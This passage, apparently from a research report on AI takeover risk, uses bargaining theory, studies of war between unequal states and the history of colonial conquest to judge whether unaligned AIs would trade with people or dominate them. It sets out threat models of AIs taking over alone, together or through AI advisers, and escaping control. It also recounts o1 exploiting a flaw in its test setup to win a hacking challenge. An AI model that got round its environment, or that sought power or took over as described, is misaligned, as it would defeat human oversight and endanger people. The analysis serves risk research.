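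In episode 44 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Salib discussed another difficulty, which is whether a company could profit from building AIs that have rights (2025). If the AI keeps what it earns, its maker has less reason to build it, and a company in a country without such rights would have an advantage.

### Barnett's case for compromise

Barnett (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a post about Salib and Goldstein's paper, wrote that the paper matched many of his own thoughts, but he puts less weight on a single contest between humanity and an AI. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he thinks it more likely that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead, and then to get jobs and buy what they want. Since trade creates wealth, their presence could leave people better off. *Consider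 granting AIs freedom* proposes that when AI agents ask for autonomy, people could grant it and gradually bring them into the legal system, rather than look for better ways to contain them, though it describes this as a seemingly risky response to signs that an AI's goals differ from ours.

Barnett's argument works best in a world of many AIs, none of which could take over alone and each of which relies on the law to protect its property from the others. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* partly supports him. It argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on an assumption about how powerful the AIs are, and that without that assumption, AIs face more complicated trade-offs. But AIs that are each too weak to take over alone might do so together. They would want laws that protected them from one another, but those laws need not protect people.

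Compromise can also fail when both sides would benefit from it, for the reasons that Goldstein gives in his paper on war.

Even a successful compromise might leave people with very little, because the most they can demand is what the AI would lose by fighting a war. In the most lopsided of the earlier bargaining examples where the weaker side could still keep anything, it kept between 0.1% and 0.2% of the pot. If 8 billion people lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would take up about 4% of the Earth's land, and they would need more for farms. A deal could therefore be better than war for both sides and still leave too little for most people to live on.

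### A little sunlight

Some people hope that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Even AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy.

Yudkowsky answers that an agent has no reason to do something merely because it would use few of its resources. The same fraction of French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. If he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to spend it on. Nate Soares, who helped prove the theorem about taking resources from regions an agent is indifferent to, has given much the same answer.

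People couldn't easily buy the light either. They would have to use it to make more of something the AIs wanted than the AIs could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do that. In the terms used above, he expects *R* to be greater than *T*.

An AI might not want all of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky grants that some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but says that AI companies profit from systems that don't give up. In one test, OpenAI's o1 had to break into a computer that a bug had kept from starting. It found a flaw in the test setup, started a new copy of the computer and made it output the secret text needed to win. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting all of the Sun's light. His stronger point is that one AI that does want it all is enough to use up the light, however many others are content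 with less.

A reader who commented on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* accepted that AIs that don't care about people wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight. That leaves AIs that care very slightly, and so are not quite unaligned. Christiano and Carlsmith have discussed whether a little kindness would be enough. If an AI that controlled all the Sun's light valued human survival at one billionth of everything it could do with that light, it would spare Earth, because doing so would take less than half a billionth of the light.

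An AI trained on human writing might well learn that much concern, since people spend small sums on animals that can do nothing for them in return. But the AI would have to care that people live as they wish, and it might be just as satisfied with keeping a few of them in a zoo.

Sparing Earth would take a tiny share of an AI's resources only if the AI already had the rest of the solar system. Before that, Earth's land and energy would be almost everything it could reach, and a concern for people of one part in a billion would not outweigh them. Such a slight concern also would not stop the AI from taking control in the first place. It might lead the AI to neglect people rather than destroy them once it had the solar system's resources, if they had survived until then.

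## Wars between states of unequal and changing strength

In the bargaining model, two unequal states have as wide a range of possible deals as two equal ones, so inequality alone implies neither war nor peace. Political scientists have traditionally given two opposing answers. Balance-of-power theorists expect peace when rivals are about equally strong. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, explains that no world government restrains states, so nobody can stop a state with a large lead from imposing its will on the others. Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, predicts peace when one state is much stronger than the rest. The dominant state runs the international order to suit itself, and weaker states put up with this because they would lose a war. The risk of war rises when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as strong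 as the dominant state.

The two theories are partly about different things, since balance-of-power theorists worry about domination as well as conflict. A strong state may not have to fight to impose its will, so the peace Organski describes between unequal states could exist because the weaker ones have given in.

### Counting wars between pairs of states

Researchers usually test these predictions by listing pairs of states over many years and comparing the pairs that fought with those that didn't. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, did this for all pairs from 1816 to 1965. Pairs of nearly equal strength were more war-prone when he looked at relative strength alone. When he also considered other conditions, pairs in which neither side was overwhelmingly stronger were still more war-prone, but this condition ranked only fifth of six in importance, while a shared border ranked first.

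Organski wrote mainly about the few states at the top of the world order. Lemke and Werner, in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), extended his theory to regional orders and treated an unusually large military build-up as a sign that a state wanted change. They found war significantly more likely when the contenders were about equal in power, and when the challenger's build-up exceeded the dominant state's.

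Unequal pairs of states tend to fight less, but *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) found that one-sided growth in a pair raises the risk of conflict overall. Large, powerful states have more opportunities and stronger incentives to fight. If two states each have a strength of 10 and one grows to 40, the pair becomes less equal, which goes with less conflict, but it also contains a more powerful state, which goes with more. For understanding what happens when one agent becomes much stronger than the others, comparing a pair before and after such growth is more useful than comparing pairs that have always been equal with pairs that have always been unequal.

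Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that equal power causes conflict. Differences in power between states change little over time, and states tend to enter the international system in regional clusters. Neighbours that become independent together may be about equally strong and also have unsettled borders, and they could be fighting over those borders. When Gibler controlled for the conditions in which states entered the system, the link between equal power and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link between equal power and wars either.

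He also credits a colleague with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions. Equal pairs could still be more war-prone, because there may be many more unequal pairs. If 900 unequal pairs each have a 1% chance of war and 100 equal pairs each have a 3% chance, we should expect nine wars between unequals and three between equals.

Power is also hard to measure. A state usually gets weaker the further from home it fights, so two states that look equal on paper may be very unequal where they meet. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers have generally overlooked this, and reports that they still disagree about whether disputes are more likely when states are equal or when one is much stronger. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, complains that such tests distort both theories, partly by ignoring alliances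 and geography. I would not rely much on either theory as a general law.

### Peace that hides submission

All these studies count fighting. In the earlier bargaining example, a state with a 95% chance of winning demands 96% of the pot and gets it. The studies would record this as a peaceful year, the same as if the state had demanded nothing.

Between 1938 and 1940, Germany annexed Austria and dismantled Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All five states lost their independence without fighting a war to keep it. A low rate of war between unequal states could therefore mean either that the strong are restrained or that they are so frightening that nobody resists. To tell which, we would need to know what the stronger states demanded and what the weaker ones gave up, as well as whether they fought.

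### When one great power catches up with another

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made the danger of power transitions famous under the name "Thucydides's Trap". Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war between them inevitable. In *Destined for War* (2017), Allison listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war.

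Critics have objected to how Allison chose his cases. Historians pay more attention to a rise that ended in a great war than to one that passed quietly, so his list could easily leave out peaceful transitions. If he had missed 12 of them, the share that ended in war would fall from 75% to 43%. Some of his cases also last half a century or more, which gives two great powers time to fight over many things besides their relative strength.

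In a preventive war the declining side attacks first, but it did not start all 12 of these wars. Allison treats Japan as the rising power in its war with the United States, yet Japan attacked first, even though the United States had a much larger economy and was about to get stronger still. His list supports the claim that great powers used to fight often better than the claim that being overtaken makes them fight. Both of his cases from after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany, ended without a war between the rivals.

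### Why the stronger side sometimes loses

Once a war has started, the stronger side usually wins. Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 wars since 1800 between very unequal sides in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) and a later book of the same name. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but it won less often over time.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side | Share with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
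| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

(The last column is from the article, which covers slightly fewer wars.)

Arreguín-Toft explains these defeats by how the two sides' strategies interact. A side fights directly if it tries to destroy the enemy's forces or block their attack, and indirectly if it tries to break the enemy's will to continue, as guerrillas do when they avoid battles and wear an army down, or as an invader does when it kills civilians. When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage. When they use opposite approaches, the war lasts longer (4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7), and the stronger side's public or elites may tire of a war they had expected to win quickly. The stronger side won 76% of the wars with matching approaches and only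 37% of those with opposite ones.

Andrew Mack's older explanation is that only the weak fight for survival, so the strong give up first. Arreguín-Toft replies that this would be as true in 1820 as in 1970, so it can't explain the trend.

His own theory doesn't explain much of the trend either. Opposite approaches became about 16 percentage points more common between the first period and the last. If the stronger side's odds in each kind of war had stayed the same, this shift would have lowered its overall success rate by six or seven points, but the rate fell by 39. The result also depends on only 22 wars with opposite approaches, compared with 151 with matching ones, according to a table from the book that the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduced. The other explanations he considers, such as the spread of nationalism and of modern weapons, could account for much of the decline.

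The gaps in power were also smaller than they sound. Arreguín-Toft measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, and included a war if one side's product was at least ten times the other's. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent would qualify. In 1965 the United States had about ten times the population and ten times the soldiers of North Vietnam. Even against advantages this large, the weaker side could still kill many of the stronger side's soldiers.

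The share of wars won by weak states tells us little about the prospects of a weak state picked at random, because we see only the wars that happened. Suppose 100 weak states face a demand to submit. Eighty have a 5% chance of winning a war and give in, while 20 have a 50% chance and fight. The weak states would win half of the wars fought, but only 14 out of 100 if all of them fought.

The results also depend on what counts as winning. Arreguín-Toft coded stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which makes sense if that side was trying to change something. But North Vietnam's victory didn't give it any power over the United States. The weaker side usually wins by getting the stronger side to go home, and being left alone is what the Melians asked of Athens.

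How hard it is for the strong to win depends on what they want. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan found that the most powerful states failed to achieve their objectives in 39% of their military operations since the Second World War, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* reports that major powers succeeded in 75% of interventions when they could get what they wanted by brute force alone, but in fewer than half when they needed the target to comply. The first kind lasted 15 months on average and the second 36. So a conqueror who wants obedient taxpayers has a harder job than one who only wants the land, and weak parties whose labour nobody needs lose one of their better means of resistance.

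Guerrillas also depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach. Arreguín-Toft notes that Boer commanders in South Africa kept fighting in 1900 partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost. Against an opponent with no scruples, guerrilla war would protect the weak only if it made victory not worth pursuing.

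### Would a lead in AI provoke an attack?

Some strategists worry that the next great power transition could take only months. If AI systems began to improve themselves, one country might gain a decisive lead over the others, and a rival that saw this coming would have a motive for preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) considers whether the United States or China would attack for this reason.

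Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. A cyberattack might not stop the rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly improving very fast. They add that the United States and China might fight anyway over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

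AI capability is also harder to measure than the number of missiles or the size of an army, which makes the problem of hidden strength worse. Each side may misjudge the gap between them, and one side could enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its defences.

Fearon is less worried. In a 2025 RAND volume on the AI race, he argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still destroy the leader's cities. Other analysts worry that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

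Much depends on this disagreement in the bargaining model. Suppose a nuclear war would destroy 90% of the pot and the two sides are evenly matched today, so each could expect 5% from fighting now. If the side that falls behind keeps its deterrent, it can probably bargain for more than 5% later, and it has no reason to attack. If it expects the leader's AI to disarm it, it can expect nothing later. Even if the leader offers it everything today, it then does better to fight now if it gives the future more than 19 times the weight of the present. This means a discount factor above 0.95, which is not unusually patient if each round lasts a year. Because the lagging side acts on its beliefs, an unfounded fear of losing the deterrent is as dangerous as a justified one.

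Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), hope to prevent the shift in power itself by deterring states from racing for dominance. They propose that each state threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. Sabotage would destroy far less than a nuclear war, so the threat is easier to believe. But each state would have to know how far its rivals had got, be able to stop them, and trust them not to retaliate with something worse. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough.

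They also reject Fearon's suspicion of a threat that nobody can clearly define, arguing that something can be hard to imagine and still be likely. In their view, asking only which country would win leaves out the possibility that the AI escapes control and dominates both.

### Why weak states survive

Half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, according to the description of the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's book *State Death*. In an earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, and that location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland, which its neighbours divided among themselves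 in the eighteenth century, was a buffer state.

Fazal also found that conquest and occupation almost stopped eliminating states after 1945. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is probably an exception. *What's the difference?* (2022) reports from her book that most states that have disappeared more recently did so by agreement, either uniting, like the two Yemens, or splitting up, like Czechoslovakia. Fazal attributes the decline in states lost to conquest to a norm against it that the League of Nations first wrote down and the United States enforced after the Second World War.

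Douglas Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, counted more kinds of state. He included "territorial contenders", which control land and people without diplomatic recognition, as Somaliland did for decades. He too found that strength was unrelated to survival. In his chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), he looked only at the developing world and found that deaths had become rarer after 1945 among contenders but not among recognised states. This fits poorly with Fazal's explanation, since a norm between sovereign states should protect recognised states first. However, Lemke defines state death unusually broadly. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch notes in a review that the definition includes cases where a contender takes over the government, which a norm against foreign conquest was never meant to prevent.

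The norm hasn't stopped states from taking smaller pieces of land. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small, targeted seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*. This looks like the pattern in Fearon's model, in which a state loses a little at a time.

Nuclear weapons are another likely reason for the change. Levy (2017) writes in *War and Peace* that great powers have arguably not fought each other since the Second World War, the longest such peace in 500 years. A nuclear bomb lets a small country do enormous damage to a large one, so the share destroyed by war stays high however unequal their armies are. Allies have a similar effect for states without such weapons, because their forces add to the damage an attacker would suffer.

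Conquest has also become less profitable for rich countries. Occupying a hostile population takes many soldiers, whose labour is expensive, and farmland and raw materials now matter less to a modern economy. The tax that a conqueror could collect from a country's people is therefore usually worth more than its empty land. Even a state that does not rule another country's people can nearly always benefit from trading with them.

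None of this makes a weak state safe. Fazal has called Russia's invasion of Ukraine the most threatening test of the norm against conquest since the Second World War. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, and no ally had a treaty duty to fight for it. Other states nevertheless sent weapons and money that helped it resist a much larger neighbour, partly because they feared what Russia might do next if it won.

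## European conquest and colonial settlement

No norm against conquest protected the peoples whom Europeans colonised after 1492, and many faced far better weapons. Some still traded with Europeans for two centuries, while others had almost died out within fifty years of the first settlement. Much of this difference depended on whether the colonists had come for labour, furs or land.

### Mexico and Peru

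Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with 500 or 600 men, about 15 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Kokotajlo (2020) recounts in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that Cortés fought some local peoples on his way inland and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily in the capital, and Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. In 1520 the city rebelled, the emperor died, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses.

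The Spaniards took refuge in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and raised a general revolt. When Cortés began the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Smallpox brought by the Spaniards had killed thousands in the capital and badly weakened its army, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. The city fell that August.

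Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. An epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland from earlier Spanish settlements, had killed the emperor and his heir, and two of his other sons had just fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he had some 40,000 soldiers nearby and thought he had little to fear. Pizarro's men ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom in gold and executed him in 1533. With local allies they took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

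Capturing the emperor Atahualpa gave the 168 Spaniards far more bargaining power than their numbers alone would have. His soldiers could have overwhelmed them, but only by risking the life of the one person whose orders held the empire together. In the bargaining model, such a hostage raises the share that a fight would destroy, at least for the side that wants him back.

The conquerors wanted gold and silver, and people to mine the metal and grow their food. They left many local lords in place to collect tribute, as the Aztecs had done, and the Crown granted individual Spaniards the labour and tribute of particular communities. In the report's earlier terms, they were taxing people rather than replacing them. They also broke the treaties with their allies and came to rule them too.

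### Three conquerors as a precedent

Kokotajlo's post for the research group AI Impacts added a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque. In 1506 he helped plan a Portuguese campaign to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, and he usually had about a thousand European soldiers to carry it out. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo credits him with completing the plan by 1513, although Albuquerque never took Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea.

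Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, even with a tiny share of the world's resources and very little knowledge of the place it is invading. It needs better technology and cunning than its enemies, but not by much. It can even succeed despite infighting, as Cortés did after defeating a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

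Kokotajlo doesn't think technology is the whole explanation. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, guesses that the conquerors' other advantage was experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for more than a hundred years, whereas Atahualpa had no experience of people who kidnapped emperors. If he is right, an AI takeover could begin with one group of people using AI advisers to defeat another, rather than with robots fighting people. The group might find by the end that the advisers were in charge.

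Historians now credit the defeat of the Aztecs to a large coalition rather than to a few hundred Spaniards. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that native allies did most of the fighting, and that Spanish accounts, many of them written to win rewards from the king, played this down. The Tlaxcalans were fighting their own war against an old enemy and found the Spaniards useful. This leaves open why the Spaniards, the coalition's smallest member, ended up ruling the rest. The coalition account makes Kokotajlo's comparison of troop numbers less impressive, but it fits his point about advisers well.

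The Spaniards came to dominate their allies partly because the allies had been rivals for generations and didn't unite against them after the Aztecs were defeated. More Spaniards kept arriving while epidemics killed the allies, so much of the gap in power opened after the victory. By then, the Tlaxcalans had already helped to destroy the only neighbour strong enough to balance Spain.

Disease also makes it hard to say how much the conquerors' skill mattered. Kokotajlo accepts that disease probably helped Cortés and Pizarro, mainly by spreading chaos, but did not help Afonso. Even if an epidemic cut an empire's strength by nine-tenths, an invader with a thousandth of its original troops would still face odds of a hundred to one. But an epidemic that kills the emperor and his heir weakens the empire by more than the number of deaths alone would. In Peru, those two deaths set off the civil war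 that Pizarro exploited.

Would-be conquerors failed more often than Kokotajlo allows. He denies that he chose his cases to suit his conclusion, arguing that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence and that the conquerors had not failed many times first. But *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, by the legal scholar Eric Kades, recounts how Native peoples repeatedly drove Spanish expeditions out of Florida. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had come to arrest Cortés, marched inland there in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four people from his expedition reached Mexico. In southern Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor to seize, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for three centuries. The famous conquests support the modest claim that such takeovers are occasionally possible, but they don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

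### Furs, wool and farmland

The Hudson's Bay Company, which the English king chartered in 1670, claimed more than a third of what is now Canada and barely tried to govern it. It wanted beaver pelts, and native trappers were far better at getting them than Englishmen. For most of its first century it kept at most a few hundred men in posts near the bay, where people brought furs to trade for guns, kettles and cloth. It paid more where French traders competed for the same furs. When smallpox reached the northern plains in 1837, the company's traders vaccinated many of the people they dealt with. They may have acted partly out of kindness, but the company also depended on these people for furs.

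The French mainly traded furs and needed native trappers, while the British cleared forests for farms and so destroyed native hunting grounds. Kades suggests that this is why the French got on better with native peoples than the British did.

In 1870 the Hudson's Bay Company handed its territory over to Canada, which wanted farmland and a railway to the Pacific. Within a few years the government had made treaties that confined the peoples of the plains to reserves. When the bison had nearly disappeared, officials withheld food from hungry bands to make them comply. These were largely the same peoples in the same places as before, so differences in their character or culture do not explain the change in how outsiders treated them.

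The colonists in Tasmania wanted land but had almost no need for Aboriginal labor, because Britain had founded a penal colony there in 1803 and convicts did the work. Fighting was fairly limited until the 1820s, when sheep farmers spread across the grassland where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo. In the war that followed, Aboriginal fighters killed about 200 colonists, and the colonists probably killed several times as many Aboriginal people. By the early 1830s, only a few hundred of the several thousand Aboriginal people remained. The government moved about 200 of them to an island in Bass Strait, where most died, mainly of disease. By 1847 only 47 were left.

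Some Aboriginal Tasmanians survived because sealers on the Bass Strait islands wanted their labour. The sealers had taken Aboriginal women, often by force, partly because the women were expert seal hunters. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today are descended from those women.

The colonists of New Zealand wanted land too, but at first they were too weak to take it. In 1840 there were about 2,000 Europeans and perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of whom had muskets. In the Treaty of Waitangi, signed that year, the British Crown promised Māori undisturbed possession of their lands and gained the sole right to buy any they wished to sell. For some years Māori sold land and grew much of the colonists' food. By the end of the 1850s the colonists were the majority. In 1860 the governor sent troops to enforce a land purchase that the leading local chief had forbidden, and in 1863 the army invaded the Waikato,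 the centre of a movement against land sales. More than 10,000 British soldiers fought a few thousand warriors. The British suffered heavy losses attacking Māori earthworks, but the government won most of the campaigns and confiscated about three million acres. Afterwards it got more land for the colonists without fighting, through a court that turned tribal land into individual titles, which were easier to buy.

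### "Raid or Trade?"

The same turn from treaties to war happened in the United States, and two economists tried to explain it. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, treated each conflict over land as a series of choices. Each side first decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press, they can negotiate a transfer or fight. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, put the second choice into an equation. Each side's surplus from trading is

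*S* = cost of fighting − gain from fighting − cost of trading

and a deal is possible when the two surpluses add up to more than zero. This is close to the bargaining model of war, with the addition that negotiating has a cost too.

When war is the alternative to a sale, the price of land depends on how each side would do in a war. Suppose a tract is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the tribe that lives there. A war would cost each side 20, a negotiation would cost each side 5, and the winner of a war keeps the land. If each side is equally likely to win, the settlers expect 30 from fighting, so they would pay up to 65 for the land instead. The tribe expects 10 from fighting, so it would sell for as little as 15. Without the threat of war, it would have asked for at least 65.

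| Settlers' chance of winning | Who pays for the settlers' side of the war | Most the settlers would pay | Least the tribe would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The settlers | 65 | 15 |
| 90% | The settlers | 25 | Nothing |
| 90% | Taxpayers elsewhere pay three-quarters | 10 | Nothing |

A deal is possible in all three rows, but the third leaves little room for error. If the tribe wrongly believes that the odds are still even, it holds out for 15. Settlers who pay for their own wars would agree to that, but settlers with a subsidised army would fight.

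The historical record roughly fits this pattern. In each decade between 1790 and 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with tribes than it fought battles with them, according to a summary in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War, and in 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with tribes. By then the United States had ratified about 368 treaties, according to American Indian's *1871*.

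Anderson and McChesney blamed much of the change on the standing army. Until the 1840s, settlers who wanted a tribe's land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to buy it. The Mexican War gave the country a permanent army, and the Civil War made it larger. Settlers could then lobby Washington to take land for them at other people's expense. Officers also gained promotion and fame from fighting. Anderson and McChesney wrote that an army creates "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare" (quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*).

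They also gave other explanations. Each side could misjudge the other's strength, and negotiating with many western tribes was harder because they were nomadic and had no leader who could hold every warrior to a bargain. Those tribes are a problem for the argument about the army, because the frontier reached them in the same decades that the army grew. The settler population was also growing fast, so the timing of the battles alone can't separate these causes.

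Candela and Geloso chose to study Acadia, in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, because nobody there could pass the burden of war on to others. French settlers lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century without violence between them. The French state barely taxed or defended the settlers, so anyone who started a war would have had to fight it. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent a regiment of 1,200 soldiers in 1665, when the colony had only 3,215 people, and the soldiers campaigned against the Mohawk at France's expense.

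Acadia is an imperfect test because the settlers farmed mostly on tidal marshes they had drained themselves, so they took little that the Mi'kmaq used. The peace ended in 1755, when British forces deported most of the Acadians, and settlers from New England later took over their farms. New Zealand fits the theory better. British taxpayers paid for most of the soldiers who fought there in the early 1860s, and colonists who wanted Māori land had good reason to welcome the troops.

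Who pays for the fighting may matter more than whether the fighters are professionals. In California in the 1850s, militias and armed settlers did much of the killing of Native people, and the state and federal governments paid many of the militias' expenses.

### Bargains made under threat

Anderson and McChesney count a signed treaty as trade. Kades accepts much of their economics but calls the choice between raiding and trading a "false dichotomy". American negotiators used whatever combination of real payments, bluff, bribes, fraud and threats got the land most cheaply. Open war was expensive and deadly for the colonists. In King Philip's War of the 1670s, New England tribes damaged or destroyed more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed about one in twelve of its men. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that war could win only the tribes' land, which was cheaper to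 buy.

Kades sets out the bargaining as a game, with the United States' payoff first in each cell.

| | The tribe is tough | The tribe is conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is tough | 2, 0 | 9, 1 |
| The United States is conciliatory | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If neither side gives way, they go to war, which destroys most of the gains, so each side does best to give way if it is sure that the other won't. The Americans, the stronger side, don't automatically get their payoff of 9, because the tribe would get 7 if it could convince them that it would rather fight than give way.

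The Americans had several ways to make sure the tribe yielded. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could buy land from tribes, as only the Crown could in New Zealand, so no rival buyer could bid up the price. Settlers also made the land less valuable to its owners by living near it. They brought disease and drove away game, and a tribe that could no longer hunt had less reason to stay. In the example above, if the land were worth 30 to the tribe instead of 60, the least the tribe would accept at even odds would fall from 15 to nothing. Kades argues that laws encouraging compact settlement strengthened these effects.

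Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model such pressure. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, the native people choose how much to resist, and then the settlers offer to buy the land. If the native people refuse, there is a war. The settlers use violence early because it lowers the price they pay later. They use more of it when resistance is harder for the native people or when the native people are more attached to the land, and less when outside supporters make resistance easier. This result is theoretical, but it explains how a sale can follow coercion even when no battle is recorded.

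*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) uses a computer to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911, and ranks them by how harsh their terms were for the tribes. The terms grew harsher in the 1820s, as the United States became stronger and the tribes weaker. The end of formal treaty-making in 1871 made little difference to the terms.

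So the tribes' treaty terms worsened while treaties still far outnumbered battles. Counting battles would put the start of the trouble in the 1840s or later, long after the United States had begun to dictate what the tribes received. In this respect the early treaties resemble peaceful years between unequal states, when the weaker state may already have given in.

Kades probably understates the violence. He cites an estimate that whites killed about 5,200 native people in massacres, battles with the army and civilian attacks. The historian Benjamin Madley has since counted more than 9,000 killings in California alone between 1846 and 1873.

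### Labour, land and disease

Death tolls were not always lower where conquerors wanted labour or goods than where they wanted land, even though they had more reason to keep people alive. In central Mexico, where the Spaniards wanted workers, the population fell by perhaps 80% or more in the century after the conquest. In New Zealand, where colonists wanted farmland, the Māori population fell by about half between 1840 and the 1890s.

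Most of that difference is probably due to disease. Smallpox killed people whether Europeans meant to trade with them, tax them or drive them out. Kades reports that the Mohawk, who traded furs with the Dutch, fell from about 8,100 people to 2,000 in a single epidemic in the 1630s. But we can't fully separate deaths from disease from deaths the colonists caused, because hungry, overworked or displaced people die of infections that they might otherwise survive. Aboriginal Tasmanians, for example, died of illness on the island in Bass Strait after the government moved them there.

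A master's need for labour also protects workers only if he expects to need the same ones later. The Spaniards on Hispaniola, their first colony in the Caribbean, forced the Taíno to mine gold and replaced those who died with captives from other islands and later from Africa. The Taíno had been dying in large numbers for years before the first recorded smallpox epidemic there, in 1518. On the mainland, a Spaniard's right to a community's labour usually lasted for his own life and that of one heir. As in Mancur Olson's account of bandits, the Crown was a milder master than the colonists because it expected to collect taxes for much longer. In 1542 it tried to curb the worst abuses with new laws, but it was too far away to control the colonists, and those in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws.

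The best-known cases may be unrepresentative, as with Allison's list of rival powers, because they are the most dramatic conquests. Even a complete list would make it hard to separate the effects of power from those of aims, because the colonists' aims changed along with their power. Europeans traded for furs or signed generous treaties mostly when there were few of them, and demanded land once there were many. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a practical alternative for colonial powers that couldn't defeat the tribes, and later ones as a buyer's market. When Canada took over from the Hudson's Bay Company, the newcomers' power and aims changed at about the same time, so either could explain the change in outcome.

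The Inuit of the Canadian Arctic are a useful, if imperfect, case for separating the effects of unequal power from those of competition for land. By the twentieth century Canada could have removed them all, but outsiders never wanted most of their land because nobody could farm there and few wanted to stay. The government did interfere in their lives. It sent children away to school, and in the 1950s it moved some families to the far north, partly to strengthen Canada's claim to the islands. But settlers never displaced the Inuit, who still make up more than four-fifths of the population of Nunavut.

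## Fights between animals of the same species

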